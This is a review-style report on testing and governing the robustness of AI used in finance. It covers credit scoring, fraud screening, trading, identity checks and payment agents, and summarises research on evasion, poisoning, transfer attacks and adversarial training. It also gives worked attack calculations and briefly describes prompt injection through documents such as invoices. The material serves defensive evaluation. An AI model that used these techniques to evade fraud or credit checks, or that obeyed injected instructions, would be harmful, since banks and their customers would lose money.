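# Evaluating and governing the robustness of AI in finance

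## Financial AI systems and what robustness means for them

Banks, insurers and trading firms use artificial intelligence (AI) to decide who gets a loan, which card payments to stop, when to buy and sell, and whether new customers are who they claim to be. Some now let language models, the technology behind chatbots, look up accounts and start payments. Robustness is how well such a system keeps making acceptable decisions when its inputs, data or surroundings change, whether through manipulation or otherwise. Evaluating robustness means measuring it by testing, and governing it means deciding who runs the tests, who checks them, and who can halt a system that fails.

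### Five kinds of system

A credit-scoring model uses a loan application (income, job, amount wanted) and credit bureau records to estimate the chance that the borrower will default. Software then compares the estimate with a cut-off and approves, declines or prices the loan, often before anyone has read the application.

Fraud screening scores each payment using the amount, the merchant, the time and the card's history. A high score blocks the payment or sends it to an analyst. Anti-money-laundering (AML) screening looks for suspicious patterns across many transfers and accounts, and its alerts go to compliance staff, who may have to report them to the authorities. Card fraud cost $33.41 billion worldwide in 2024. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a set of standard tests for fraud and credit models, notes that no bank can afford to review every transaction by hand.

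Trading models use prices, order books (lists of standing offers to buy and sell) and sometimes news to produce a forecast or an order. In high-frequency trading, the order goes out within milliseconds, too fast for a person to step in.

Banks check identity as part of the "know your customer" (KYC) controls they apply before opening an account. The applicant submits a photograph of an identity document and a selfie or short video. The system measures how closely the faces match and assesses whether a live person is in front of the camera. Passing the check can allow someone to open an account or regain access to one.

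The newest kind of system is the agent, a language model that can take actions through software tools. It takes in text from almost anywhere, including customers' messages, uploaded documents, search results and the output of other programs. It produces text and calls to tools, and these calls may move money.

Outsiders supply at least part of the input in all five. A system's attack surface is the set of points where an outsider or a dishonest insider can influence what the system learns, reads or does.

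### One card-fraud model from training to daily use

*When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey, divides a financial AI system's life into three stages: training and updating, deployment and decision, and operation with monitoring and feedback. Qingwen Zeng leads the survey and Xitong Zeng leads *FraudBench*; the two teams share several members. A card-fraud model goes through the three stages as follows.

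The bank first gathers past payments, each labeled fraudulent or legitimate, and trains a model to tell the two apart. A common choice is gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up the results of many small decision trees. Neural networks do not consistently outperform it on data in tables. Anyone who can get fraudulent payments recorded as legitimate can influence the model before it makes any decisions.

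Then the bank uses the model to screen live payments. When a customer taps a card, the model scores the payment, and the bank blocks it if the score is above the threshold. A thief with a stolen card can choose the amount, the shop and the time, but cannot change the card's past transactions.

In daily operation, analysts investigate alerts, customers call about blocked cards, and the bank monitors the figures for unusual changes. The bank uses what it learns to label data for the next round of training. These labels are imperfect because the bank may never learn whether a payment it blocked was fraudulent, and it records a theft that no cardholder notices as a legitimate purchase.

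### How to read the scores

Accuracy, the most familiar performance measure, is misleading for fraud detection because fraud is rare. In a widely used public dataset of 284,807 card payments, 0.17% are fraudulent, so a model that approved every payment would be 99.83% accurate while detecting no fraud.

Recall is the share of frauds that the model catches, so catching 136 out of 170 gives a recall of 80%. False positives are honest payments that the model flags. If it flags 1% of honest payments, it annoys about 998 customers, and its precision, the share of alerts that concern real fraud, is only 12%.

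AUC ("area under the curve") summarizes a model's performance across all possible thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen fraud gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest payment, so 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Because honest payments far outnumber frauds, a model can have a high AUC and still raise more false alarms than analysts can handle. Zeng and colleagues therefore use PR-AUC in *FraudBench*, which is the area under a curve of precision against recall and ignores the many honest payments that the model correctly passes.

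### Robustness and its neighbours

A good score on any of these measures describes how a model performs on the test data, while robustness concerns how it performs under other conditions. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework that the US standards agency is now revising, defines robustness as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". On a literal reading of this definition, a model that declines every applicant is robust, since its performance never varies. The definition used here excludes such a model by requiring "acceptable decisions", but someone must then specify beforehand which decisions are acceptable.

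Accuracy is closeness to the true answer, and a model can be accurate without being robust. In one trading study that the survey covers, neural networks forecast better than simple linear models on clean data but held up worse under attack. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) report in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a NIST catalogue of attacks and defences, that adversarial training, which aims to make a model more robust by training it on manipulated examples with their correct labels, usually makes the model somewhat less accurate on ordinary data.

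NIST defines reliability as performing as required for a given time under given conditions. A fraud model may do that for years of ordinary shopping, then fail in the first week of a lockdown because conditions have changed. Security means protecting a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability, which overlaps only partly with robustness. A lender can encrypt its data and secure its servers but still lend to people who inflate their income on the web form.

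Explainability can help an applicant who inflates their answers. A scorecard that awards published points for income and years in a job is easy to explain and, if nobody checks the answers, easy to game. Robustness can also preserve unfairness, since a credit model might withstand every attempt at manipulation while marking down applicants from one district for reasons unrelated to their ability to repay. Vassilev and colleagues note that making a model more robust can weaken guarantees of fairness, so a bank cannot assume that improving one will improve the other.

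### The vocabulary of failure

Evasion means making a trained model give the wrong answer by altering its input at decision time, for example a payment, an application or a photograph, without changing the model itself.

Poisoning means corrupting training data or model updates so that the model learns something wrong. The damage can outlast the attacker's access, because later decisions depend on what the model has learned.

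Prompt injection means placing text in material that a language model reads, which the model then follows as an instruction. *Adversarial AI Frameworks* (2024), by FS-ISAC, a body through which financial firms share threat information, distinguishes direct injection, where the text is in the prompt itself, from indirect injection, where it is in outside sources that the model retrieves.

Drift is a change over time in the data a model receives, or in the relationship between that data and the outcome. It can happen without an attacker, as when a rise in interest rates makes previously safe borrowers risky.

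A white-box test assumes the attacker knows the model's inner workings, such as its structure and training data. Few real fraudsters know that much, but the test shows how bad the worst case is.

In a black-box test, the attacker sees only the model's outputs and must learn by trial and error. Vassilev and colleagues consider this the most practical kind of attack and report that recent methods typically succeed in fewer than 1,000 tries.

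### The case for a framework of finance's own

Zeng and colleagues compare their survey with six earlier ones. They find that reviews of financial cybersecurity treat AI mainly as a defensive tool, while general surveys of attacks on machine learning leave out the constraints of finance. Broad surveys of AI in finance cover security as one topic among many and lack a dedicated framework for analysing attack surfaces, failure modes and robustness tests across the lifecycle.

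That claim is about research surveys and would be too strong if applied to finance. FS-ISAC had already published a list of AI threats and controls for financial firms, although the list centres on generative AI and FS-ISAC describes it as "sufficiently sector-agnostic" to serve other industries. The US Treasury has issued a framework with 230 control objectives across the lifecycle, according to American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks*. Still, a list of threats or controls does not show whether a particular model withstands those threats, which requires a test.

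The argument that robustness in finance needs its own treatment rests on five premises. One is that attackers reach the model through the market's normal channels, by placing orders, filling in applications or publishing headlines. Anyone may do these things, so keeping intruders out of the network does not prevent the attacks.

Another premise is that their changes have to be plausible. A payment cannot be negative, a loan's instalment has to agree with its size, rate and term, and an applicant can misstate income but cannot edit the credit bureau's file. The changes that a real attacker could make, given cost, law, audit and arithmetic, form the feasible set. This premise has the best evidence behind it. In *FraudBench*, Zeng and colleagues attacked a neural network trained on Lending Club loans, then discarded the altered records that broke the rules. An average of 3.7 valid records that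 fooled the model remained. When they built the loan arithmetic and the limits on what a borrower can alter into the attack itself, with the same limit on the size of the changes, the average was 2,832.3. A tester who had run only the first version would have called the model safe. The same problem appears in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026), a study of peer-to-peer lending, which acknowledges that its attacks do not fully reflect feasibility, borrowers' incentives or lenders' checks.

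Errors also differ in their consequences, which a single overall error rate does not reflect. A missed fraud loses the sum stolen, a false alarm loses some goodwill, and a missed case of money laundering may put the bank in breach of the law.

It is plausible that constant retraining gives an attacker another chance with each update, and that small corruptions can add up. But the evidence is thin, because the survey's example of gradual accumulation comes from an experiment on synthetic data with two variables.

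Lastly, a model's output triggers further automatic steps. A score blocks a payment or a forecast rebalances a portfolio, and the result may become data for the next decision. Zeng and colleagues argue that small errors can therefore grow into large and lasting ones before anyone notices. Attacks on a single model cannot show how often this happens in practice.

None of the five is unique to finance. Spammers have always used the normal channel, and Vassilev and colleagues describe the same problem with infeasible changes in tests of network-security software. Finance differs in the combination and in the specific constraints: accounting identities, trading budgets and reporting duties. This supports adapting general methods to finance more than developing new ones. It is also compatible with the contrary view that AI needs no separate risk category, provided a bank's existing model controls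 are broad enough.

### Seventeen attack types, and what they leave out

The survey sorts attacks by stage and then by the mechanism the attacker exploits. In federated learning, listed in the table, several banks train a shared model by exchanging updates to it instead of customer data, so no bank can inspect the records behind another's updates.

| Stage | Way in | Attack types | Example in finance |
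|---|---|---|---|
| Training and updating | Poisoned data | 1. labels; 2. fields within records; 3. whole records | An insider marks defaulted loans as repaid |
| Training and updating | Poisoned model updates | 4. the whole update; 5. selected parts of it; 6. a hidden trigger, or backdoor | One bank in a federated scheme sends corrupted updates |
| Deployment and decision | Altered inputs | 7. targeted edits; 8. one-step calculation; 9. repeated optimisation; 10. transfer from a substitute model | A thief adjusts a payment until it passes |
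| Operation, monitoring and feedback | Prompt injection | 11. characters; 12. words and phrases; 13. whole instructions; 14. instructions planted in outside material | An invoice carries text meant for the bank's agent |
| Operation, monitoring and feedback | Deepfakes | 15. synthetic identities; 16. face swaps; 17. forgeries built to defeat detectors | A fraudster opens an account with a borrowed face |

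The scheme is useful for tracing a threat to the point where it enters, but its placement of the last two rows is odd. A forged face takes effect when the identity check passes or fails it, and injected text takes effect when the agent reads it and acts. Both are decisions, like a model's scoring of a card payment. Vassilev and colleagues use only two stages for predictive models, training and deployment, and they count the masks and deepfakes that people showed to the identity service ID.me in 2020 as evasion. Zeng and colleagues explain that the third stage holds threats that act through workflows and human-facing interfaces after the core model is in place. This explanation sorts threats by where they enter, although the stages are supposed to show when they occur.

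The mix-up could matter to a bank that plans its tests from the table, because the bank might leave prompt injection to the people who monitor the live agent when it should test for it before launch. The mix-up also fills the third stage with entries that belong elsewhere. None of them covers an attack on monitoring or feedback, though the survey's conclusion lists the corruption of monitoring signals among the open problems.

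Some neighbouring types are also hard to tell apart. "One-step" and "repeated" describe how the attacker calculates the attack, which makes little difference to the bank that approves the payment. ScaleSign, a federated-learning attack, appears under both whole updates and selected parts.

Zeng and colleagues leave out drift, since all seventeen of their types involve an attacker. Yet they say they ask how financial AI fails under "adversarial, uncertain, or non-stationary conditions", and non-stationary means changing over time. Vassilev and colleagues also leave out failures without an attacker, but they say so at the start. The omission is serious for a lender because a recession can ruin a credit model without any attack.

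Many of the success rates in the survey come from CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles), MNIST (handwritten digits) and COCO (everyday scenes), followed by a statement that the method transfers to finance. That is a fair inference for identity checks, where the input is a picture, but only a hypothesis for loans and payments. An attacker can slightly change any pixel in a photograph, whereas most fields of a loan record are either beyond the attacker's control or tied to other fields. The Lending Club result shows how much the outcome depends on how those ties are handled. The survey also includes direct financial evidence, such as attacks on insurance-fraud, credit and trading models, which deserves far more weight than the image results. Its ratings of systemic risk, such as "very high" for backdoors, planted instructions and face swaps, are judgements rather than measured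 losses.

Zeng and colleagues put regulation and policy outside their scope, and consider governance only where it affects whether an attack is feasible, how to evaluate it or what damage it does. They leave to others stress tests across the lifecycle, benchmarks suited to finance, and coordination between machine-learning teams and risk, compliance and audit. *FraudBench* is a first step towards such benchmarks. It covers four public datasets and three families of model, and compares results with and without realistic constraints. But Zeng and colleagues treat the data there as static and do not test models on a later period than the one they were trained on, so this test does not measure the effects of drift either. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* ends with a call for tests under drift and policy changes, and for clear decision thresholds that reflect the cost of each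 kind of error.

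## Altered inputs to credit and fraud models

A credit or fraud model takes each application or payment as one row of a table, and evasion means changing some of the entries in that row. Researchers have good methods of searching for harmful changes, many adapted from image recognition. Deciding which changes the search should allow is harder, and differences in that decision account for much of the disagreement between published results.

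### The search for a harmful change

Researchers write the attacker's problem like this:

maximise L(f(x′), y) over all x′ in F(x)

Here x is the honest record, written as a list of numbers, and x′ is the altered one. The model f turns a record into a probability, and y is the true outcome, for example 1 for a loan that will default. L is the loss, which grows as the model's output moves away from y. F(x) is the feasible set, which contains every record this attacker could submit in place of x.

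Many studies replace F(x) with a simpler rule. They put all features on a common scale and let each one change by at most ε (epsilon), the attack budget. An ε of 0.1 usually means a tenth of a standard deviation, so if applicants' incomes have a standard deviation of $40,000, the attacker may misstate income by up to $4,000.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) finds an altered record in one step:

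x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(f(x), y))

The gradient, ∇L, lists how fast the loss rises as each feature increases. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry, so every feature moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss.

Suppose a lender computes a score z = 1.2 × stated debts − 0.8 × years in the job + 0.5 × loan amount, and converts it to a probability of default with p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). An applicant with z = 0 has a probability of 0.50. With a budget of 0.1 per feature, FGSM lowers the debts, raises the years and lowers the amount. The score falls by 0.12 + 0.08 + 0.05 = 0.25, and the probability drops to about 0.44. If the lender phones the employer, the applicant cannot alter the years in the job, so the score falls by only 0.17 and the probability is about 0.46. If the lender declines anyone above 0.45, the phone call changes the decision from approval to decline.

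For a linear score, no other change within the budget does better than FGSM, because the gradient points the same way everywhere. In a neural network the direction changes along the way, and one long step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(f(xₜ), y)))

The record after t steps is xₜ, and α (alpha) is the step size. If a step leaves the permitted set, the projection Π substitutes the nearest record inside it. In *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, for instance, Baviskar (2025) took ten steps of 0.01 within a budget of 0.05.

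Projection is easy when each field has only a minimum and a maximum, because any value outside that range is moved to the nearest limit. It becomes hard when a rule links several fields, as loan arithmetic does. Discarding invalid records after the search does not replace projection, as the first *FraudBench* attack on Lending Club loans showed.

### What a real attacker can change

*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 studies from finance, network security and other fields. It distinguishes three kinds of rule that a feasible record must follow. Some features, such as date of birth, cannot be changed. Values must have the right type and range, so an applicant cannot have 2.4 children or two marital statuses. Features must also agree with each other, as when total debt equals mortgage debt plus card debt. Unchangeable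 features appear in 33 studies, types and ranges in 38, and links between features in 28. Only 13 studies enforce all three, so most published success rates come from attacks that could break at least one kind of rule.

Self-reported income shows why the links between features matter. An applicant can enter any figure, but it has to be plausible for the stated job, and the lender uses it to calculate other features, such as the debt-to-income ratio. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *TabularBench*, a set of standard robustness tests, point out that an applicant may not even know these derived features exist. A tester who raises the income without updating the ratio creates a record that no applicant could produce.

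Even a valid altered record may cost an attacker more to produce than it is worth. Kireev and colleagues, in a study that Dyrmishi and colleagues cover, model the attack as a search through feasible records, where each change from one record to another has a price. The attacker looks for the least expensive series of changes that flips the decision.

The cost of forging a document helps determine whether the forgery is in the feasible set. Suppose, using invented figures, that a loan is worth $2,000 to a dishonest applicant, a forged payslip costs $300, and an applicant who is caught doesn't get the loan and loses $10,000. If the lender detects one forgery in ten, the applicant gains $500 on average. If it detects one in five, the applicant loses $700 on average. Better checking of payslips removes the forgery from the feasible set for applicants who weigh the odds, even though the model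 hasn't changed. Robustness therefore depends on both the model and the checks around it.

Researchers disagree about how much it matters whether a person would notice the altered inputs. Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, steer their attacks away from the fields a human inspector is likely to read. Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025), in *FRAUD-RLA*, reply that card-fraud investigators see only the few payments with the highest scores, so a strange-looking payment succeeds if it gets past the software. Avoiding human notice probably matters more for a large loan, which an underwriter may well review, than for a $40 card payment.

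Mathematical distance is a poor substitute for an auditor's judgement, but 34 of the 53 studies rely on it. For example, changing "employed" to "unemployed" is a tiny change by some measures because it alters only one field, but it greatly changes the application.

A test that alters one row at a time also cannot represent split payments, because the attacker replaces one record with several valid ones whose amounts must add up to the original total. Each extra payment changes the counts and totals that the bank keeps for the card. A feasible set for payments therefore has to describe whole sequences.

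### Company accounts that must still add up

The figures in company accounts must follow especially strict arithmetic rules. Investors use the figures in a listed US company's annual report to compute earnings per share, and analysts use the same figures to compute fraud scores. One widely used fraud score, the M-score, combines eight financial ratios in a published formula, and a result above −1.78 suggests manipulation. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Financial Reporting via Maximum Violated Multi-Objective Attack* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a dishonest firm could raise its earnings per share and lower its M-score at the same time.

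Two accountants and a lawyer helped the team set out what such a firm could do. Most permitted changes come in pairs. For example, inventing sales also raises the sum that customers owe by the same amount. Each change then carries through to the totals. The team limited changes to between 5% and 40% of an item's original value, and noted that real frauds have exceeded 70%.

They ran the attack on 979 annual reports from 402 companies with confirmed fraud. Its two goals were to raise earnings and lower the fraud score, but pursuing either one alone tended to set back the other. The team's own search method, which prioritizes whichever goal is lagging, met both goals in 49% of reports at the smallest budget and in 66% at a budget of 20%. Ordinary PGD, which targeted the average of the two goals, met both in less than 4%. A regulator who had tried only ordinary PGD would have thought the accounts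 almost impossible to manipulate without raising suspicion.

The results are somewhat weaker than they look. An attempt counted as a success if it raised earnings and lowered the score by any amount, so a firm that went from −1.2 to −1.3 counts, although it still looks like a manipulator. The paper's headline figure, earnings inflated by 100–200%, rests on an unusual measure, which divides the change by the average absolute value of the old and new figures. On that measure, a firm that turns any loss into any profit scores exactly 200%, however small the amounts. The averages were 33–58%. Raff and colleagues take the many failed attempts as a point in favour of traditional accounting ratios. The arithmetic does seem to restrict a dishonest firm considerably, but it still leaves room for manipulation in about half of the reports.

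### When honest behaviour becomes an attack

A borrower who pays off a credit card before applying for a mortgage and one who invents a pay rise are both changing the model's input to get a better answer. In the formula, both changes produce an x′, but they differ in their effect on y. Paying off the card may make default less likely, while inventing a pay rise doesn't improve the borrower's ability to repay. A good model should therefore respond to the repayment but not to the invented pay rise. A tester who keeps y fixed for every altered record will count the repayment as a successful attack, and a lender who then trains the model to ignore it will penalise borrowers who reduce their debt.

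Some altered inputs are accurate but still misleading. An applicant might borrow from a relative for a week so that their bank balance looks healthy on the day the lender checks it. The balance is real, but the applicant's credit risk hasn't changed. The lender can deal with this by averaging the balance over several months, without accusing anyone of fraud.

A legitimate payment may differ from an attack only in its purpose. A shopper who spreads the cost of a sofa over two cards and a criminal who breaks up a large sum can produce similar records. Under US law, splitting cash deposits to avoid a bank's reporting duty is an offence even when the money is clean. A model cannot observe purpose directly, so a benchmark that labels every split payment as an attack will overstate the number of attackers.

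Only six of the 53 studies that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed check whether the true outcome stays the same after the input is altered. Kireev and colleagues argue that it doesn't have to, because there is a threat whenever someone gets what they want with a feasible record. That seems right for card fraud, because a stolen card stays stolen whatever the thief buys. It is much less convincing for credit, where the lender wants to find people who will repay and loses nothing when an applicant becomes one of them. Testing a credit model therefore requires judging, for each editable feature, when a change would be false, when it would be cosmetic and when it would be a real improvement.

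### Tree ensembles

FGSM and PGD need a gradient, and many of the models that banks use do not have a useful one. Gradient-boosted trees and random forests (collections of decision trees that vote) produce scores that change in steps. For example, the score may stay the same as a payment rises from $101 to $140, then jump at $141 because the payment crosses a threshold in one of the trees. Between steps the gradient is zero, which gives the attack no direction to follow, so a failed gradient attack on a tree ensemble is not evidence that the model is safe.

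An attacker can instead find altered inputs that fool a model by trial and error. In 2021, Cartella and colleagues at Sony adapted three attack methods from image research to do this against XGBoost, a popular form of gradient-boosted trees. They trained the model on the German Credit dataset, which holds 1,000 loan applications with 20 fields each.

As supplied in the toolbox, all three attack methods failed on every application. The software was set to treat any score above 0.5 as a rejection, but the model's threshold was 0.192, so the search stopped too early. Once the team entered the right threshold, every attack succeeded. However, up to 87% of the altered values were impossible, such as negative counts or fractional values in yes/no fields. The success rate stayed at 100% after the team corrected those values and locked four fields, including age and credit history. The team also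 modified one attack to avoid the ten fields they expected an inspector to read, which reduced the number of changes to those fields from 592 to 214.

In one case, a rejected application passed after a change to a single field, the status of the applicant's checking account, which the team had left editable. A bank that holds the account would already know its status, so the attack would not work there. The 100% figure also assumes that the attacker can query the model as often as needed, but a lender would surely notice someone who submitted hundreds of versions of the same application.

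### How a copied model helps

The attacker can avoid that problem by training a substitute model on similar data or on a set of the real model's outputs. The attacker then searches for a harmful change on the substitute, where attempts are unlimited and nobody is watching. If the substitute is a neural network or a logistic regression, it also supplies the gradient that a tree ensemble lacks. The attacker then submits the altered record to the real system. Researchers call it transfer when a change that fools one model also fools another. Transfer happens because models trained on similar data tend to draw similar lines between good and bad cases.

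In *Foe for Fraud*, Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested whether attacks on one fraud model also work on another, using the public card-payment dataset mentioned earlier. They trained a logistic regression and used FGSM to alter the frauds it caught, which reduced its recall from 92% to 56%. They then tested the 36 altered frauds that it missed on a random forest, which missed 34 of them, a transfer rate of 94%.

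That rate leaves out the frauds on which the attack had already failed. The test set for the forest held 96 frauds, so the 34 that got through are about a third of them. Both models also learned from the same data, which is the condition most favorable to transfer. The changes are hard to interpret because the dataset replaces most of the original fields with 28 anonymous mixtures of them. FGSM shifted each of these mixtures by 2.2, in one instance from about 0 to −2.2. No cardholder can set such a quantity directly. Without a comparison with random shifts of the same size, it is also unclear how much of the effect comes from targeting and how much from moving the records far from any known fraud.

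An older study, *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records* (Fursov, Morozov and colleagues, 2021), tested a more natural attack, in which the attacker makes extra purchases. The targets were neural networks that read a customer's card history in order. The bank's model was trained on 65% of the data and the attacker's substitute on the other 35%. On a credit-default dataset, adding six transactions to the end of the history changed the prediction for 56% of clients when the substitute had the same design as the bank's model, and for 86% when the attacker had the bank's model itself. When the two designs differed, the figure was 36%, but that test also used a different type of bank model, so the comparison is not exact. All these percentages include clients whom the extra purchases made look worse, a result no borrower would want.

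Only Cartella and colleagues report a result from a live system. They used a substitute model to prepare 44 altered fraudulent transactions, then submitted them to a fraud system in commercial use. The system gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the originals and automatically accepted six (13.6%). With so few attempts, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be between about 6% and 27%. The team could not describe the system for confidentiality reasons, so nobody else can repeat the test.

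The survey by Zeng and colleagues lists transfer as a way to attack proprietary systems such as fraud-detection ensembles. The evidence supports this, but all three teams gave their attacker data very close to the defender's. Lunghi and colleagues consider this the weak point, since a fraudster would struggle to obtain a large set of payments with fraud labels. Only 15 of the 53 studies reviewed by Dyrmishi and colleagues measure transfer.

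### Learning from refusals

Lunghi and colleagues designed an attack for a thief who has no such data. Each attempt is a real payment, and the thief may lose the use of a card if the payment is refused. Lunghi and colleagues divide a payment's features into those the thief controls, such as the amount, those the thief knows but cannot change, such as fixed details of the card, and those the thief cannot see, such as totals over the card's past payments. The thief would probably need malware on the cardholder's device to see those totals.

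The attack uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that earn a reward, in this case an accepted payment. In the hardest version, tested on synthetic payments, the program controlled only the payment's own features and had no access to the history. Over 4,000 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time against a neural network and 28% of the time against a random forest.

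Before the attack, the two models performed about equally well, catching 81% and 82% of ordinary frauds. About 18% of frauds would have passed the forest anyway. The attack raised that share by ten percentage points, but nearly 2,900 payments were refused in the process, and few thieves have that many cards. The neural network was much more vulnerable, with the attack already succeeding about 80% of the time over the first 300 attempts.

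On real card data the forest did less well, with attacks succeeding 64–91% of the time. These figures are weak evidence of how often a real thief would succeed, because the dataset's fields are anonymous and the team had to choose at random which ones the attacker controlled. The datasets also contained as many frauds as honest payments, and the bank's model did not change during the attack. Even so, the difference between the two types of model recurs across the datasets, which gives a bank some reason to keep using a forest when a neural network scores the same on ordinary tests.

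### Do white-box tests overstate the danger?

Lunghi and colleagues argue that the white-box assumption, under which the attacker has full knowledge of the model, is unrealistic in card fraud. A skilled intruder might steal the model's weights once, but few thieves could do it, and the weights change whenever the bank retrains the model. Results from Fursov and colleagues support this objection. Attacks changed 86% of predictions when the attacker had full knowledge of the model, but 36% when the attacker used a substitute model of a different design.

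They also support the usual reply, since 36% is still a high rate of wrong predictions for an attacker who had no access to the bank's model. And in some areas of finance the white-box assumption is true. For example, anyone can look up the formula for the M-score. Raff and colleagues found that attacks transfer there as well. When they optimised the accounts against the M-score alone, 27–37% of the altered reports met the two original goals and also improved on a second fraud score.

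White-box tests cover every less informed attacker, as their defenders claim, only when the search for the worst case is thorough. Ordinary PGD made company accounts look nearly immune to manipulation, and a wrong threshold made XGBoost look perfect. A white-box result can therefore overstate the risk by assuming fraudsters know more than they do, or understate it by missing attacks that a better search would find. It makes sense to use white-box tests to look for weaknesses, and to base estimates of likely harm on tests that limit the number of queries and use a substitute model trained on data an outsider could get.

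### Training on altered records

The most common defence is adversarial training, which builds the attack into the learning process:

minimise over θ the average of ( the maximum of L(f(x′), y) over all x′ in F(x) )

Here θ (theta) is the model's adjustable weights. The inner part is the attacker's problem described earlier, and the outer part is ordinary training. In practice, the developer attacks a new batch of records at each training step.

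Simonetto and colleagues tested this in *TabularBench* on five types of neural network and five datasets. The credit dataset, from Lending Club, has about 1.2 million loans with 47 input features. The lender controls 19 of these features, and the attacker cannot change them. The attack tries a gradient method first. If that fails, it switches to a genetic search, which keeps the most promising altered records and recombines them. An altered record counts as a success only if it obeys the rules of the dataset.

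| Network | Ordinary training: normal accuracy | Ordinary training: under attack | Adversarial training: normal accuracy | Adversarial training: under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 7.9% | 73.9% | 70.3% |
| RLN | 68.3% | 0.0% | 69.5% | 63.0% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 2.4% | 65.5% | 10.4% |
| STG | 66.4% | 53.6% | 15.6% | 12.1% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

After ordinary training, the five networks score within about three points of each other, so a bank comparing them on accuracy could not have known that one keeps most of its performance under attack and another loses all of it. Adversarial training greatly helped TabTransformer and RLN, did little for VIME, and badly hurt STG and TabNet. The percentages probably refer only to loans that went bad. About 80% of borrowers in the data repaid, so a network that approved everyone would be right about most loans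 but would score zero on this measure.

Adversarial training usually reduces accuracy on unaltered inputs, although TabTransformer and RLN gained a little. The added computation is more certain, because a ten-step PGD attack requires about ten extra gradient calculations per batch. The training can also protect a model against only the attack used in it. Fursov and colleagues found that training on about 15,000 altered transaction histories made their model resistant to most of their attacks, but an attack that picked realistic-looking transactions still worked.

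The same team built a separate detector for altered histories. It recognised most attacks with more than 90% accuracy but did poorly on one that replaced existing transactions with realistic ones. None of the attacks was designed to fool the detector, so the test did not measure how well it detects adaptive attacks. Simonetto and colleagues regard defences not based on adversarial training as unreliable because they have tended to fail once the attacker knew about them. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that only 19 of 53 studies tested any defence, and only four tested more than one.

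*TabularBench* also compared attacks that obey the rules of the data with attacks that ignore them. For networks with ordinary training, resistance to one kind did not predict resistance to the other, so the easier, rule-free test cannot replace the realistic one. Rule-free attacks can produce impossible records, and counting these as failed attacks makes the model look safer than it is, while counting them as successes makes it look more fragile.

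The benchmark has no tree ensembles, which is a serious gap for banks. AURORA, a newer open-source tool, can test them. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates it on CatBoost, another form of gradient-boosted trees, but in a network intrusion detector rather than a financial model. Four of AURORA's five attack methods need only the model's outputs.

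AURORA gives partial credit for implausible records. A set of altered records gets full credit if its distance from the originals is within a threshold, which the tool calculates from typical values in the data. A set at twice the threshold gets a tenth of the credit, and more distant sets get less, but never zero. The validity checks Silva and colleagues describe cover whole numbers and category codes. A loan whose instalment contradicts its size and interest rate could therefore pass those checks, fall within the threshold and count as a fully realistic attack. A lender that adopted the tool would have to add checks on the arithmetic of its own products.

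## Measuring the damage in money as well as accuracy

Most attack studies report a success rate, or a fall in accuracy or AUC. These figures do not show how much money a bank would lose, because that depends on which decisions change and how much is at stake in each. To estimate the loss, the bank also needs its decision threshold and the cost of each kind of error.

### What AUC leaves out

AUC depends only on how a model ranks cases. If an attacker halved every score from a fraud model, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same. But a bank that blocks payments scoring above 0.05 would let through every fraud that used to score between 0.05 and 0.10.

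AUC also averages over decisions that the bank never makes. *One Curve, Different Weights* (Baranovski, 2026) gives the example of a lender with ten applicants, five of whom will repay, and enough money for three loans. Model A has an AUC of 0.80 and model B has 0.72. One of A's top three applicants defaults, while all of B's repay, so the lender should use B. A ranks better further down the list, where the lender has no money left to lend. Baranovski recommends comparing models at the lender's actual cut-off, by subtracting the share of defaulters approved from the share of repayers approved. That gives 0.2 for A and 0.6 for B. *The Financing of Debt Relief* (2026) similarly concludes that two firms managing overdue loans can each be right to choose a different model if they have different amounts of cash.

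Attacks that lower a model's AUC by similar amounts can cause very different losses. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that flips a decision, reduced one neural network's AUC from 0.905 to 0.856, and random noise reduced it to 0.864. But DeepFool cut the share of defaults that the network caught from 76% to 51%, while noise cut it only to 74%. Each test set held about 12,300 defaults, so DeepFool roughly doubled the number missed, from 3,000 to 6,100, while noise added about 250. Noise mainly made the network flag some 1,600 more good borrowers. Turning away a good borrower costs a lender the interest, but missing a default can cost it most of the loan.

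### The cheapest threshold for blocking a payment

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, states the general rule: choose the decision with the lowest expected cost. Let p be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, c_FP the cost of blocking an honest payment and c_FN the cost of letting a fraud through. Blocking costs (1 − p) · c_FP on average, and approving costs p · c_FN. Blocking is cheaper when

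p · c_FN > (1 − p) · c_FP

which rearranges to

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

Suppose a wrongly blocked payment costs $5 in staff time and goodwill, and a missed fraud costs $95. The threshold for blocking is 5 / (5 + 95) = 0.05. For a payment that scores 0.08, approving costs $7.60 on average and blocking costs $4.60, so the bank blocks it. If a thief alters the payment so that it scores 0.04, the expected costs become $3.80 for approving and $4.80 for blocking, so the bank approves the fraud and loses $95. A tester who used the common cut-off of 0.5 would not count this as a successful attack, because both scores are below it.

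The cost of a missed fraud usually depends on the amount, and *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) notes that each record can have its own threshold. If the bank loses the whole payment and a false alarm still costs $5, the threshold is 0.20 for a $20 payment and 0.005 for a $995 one.

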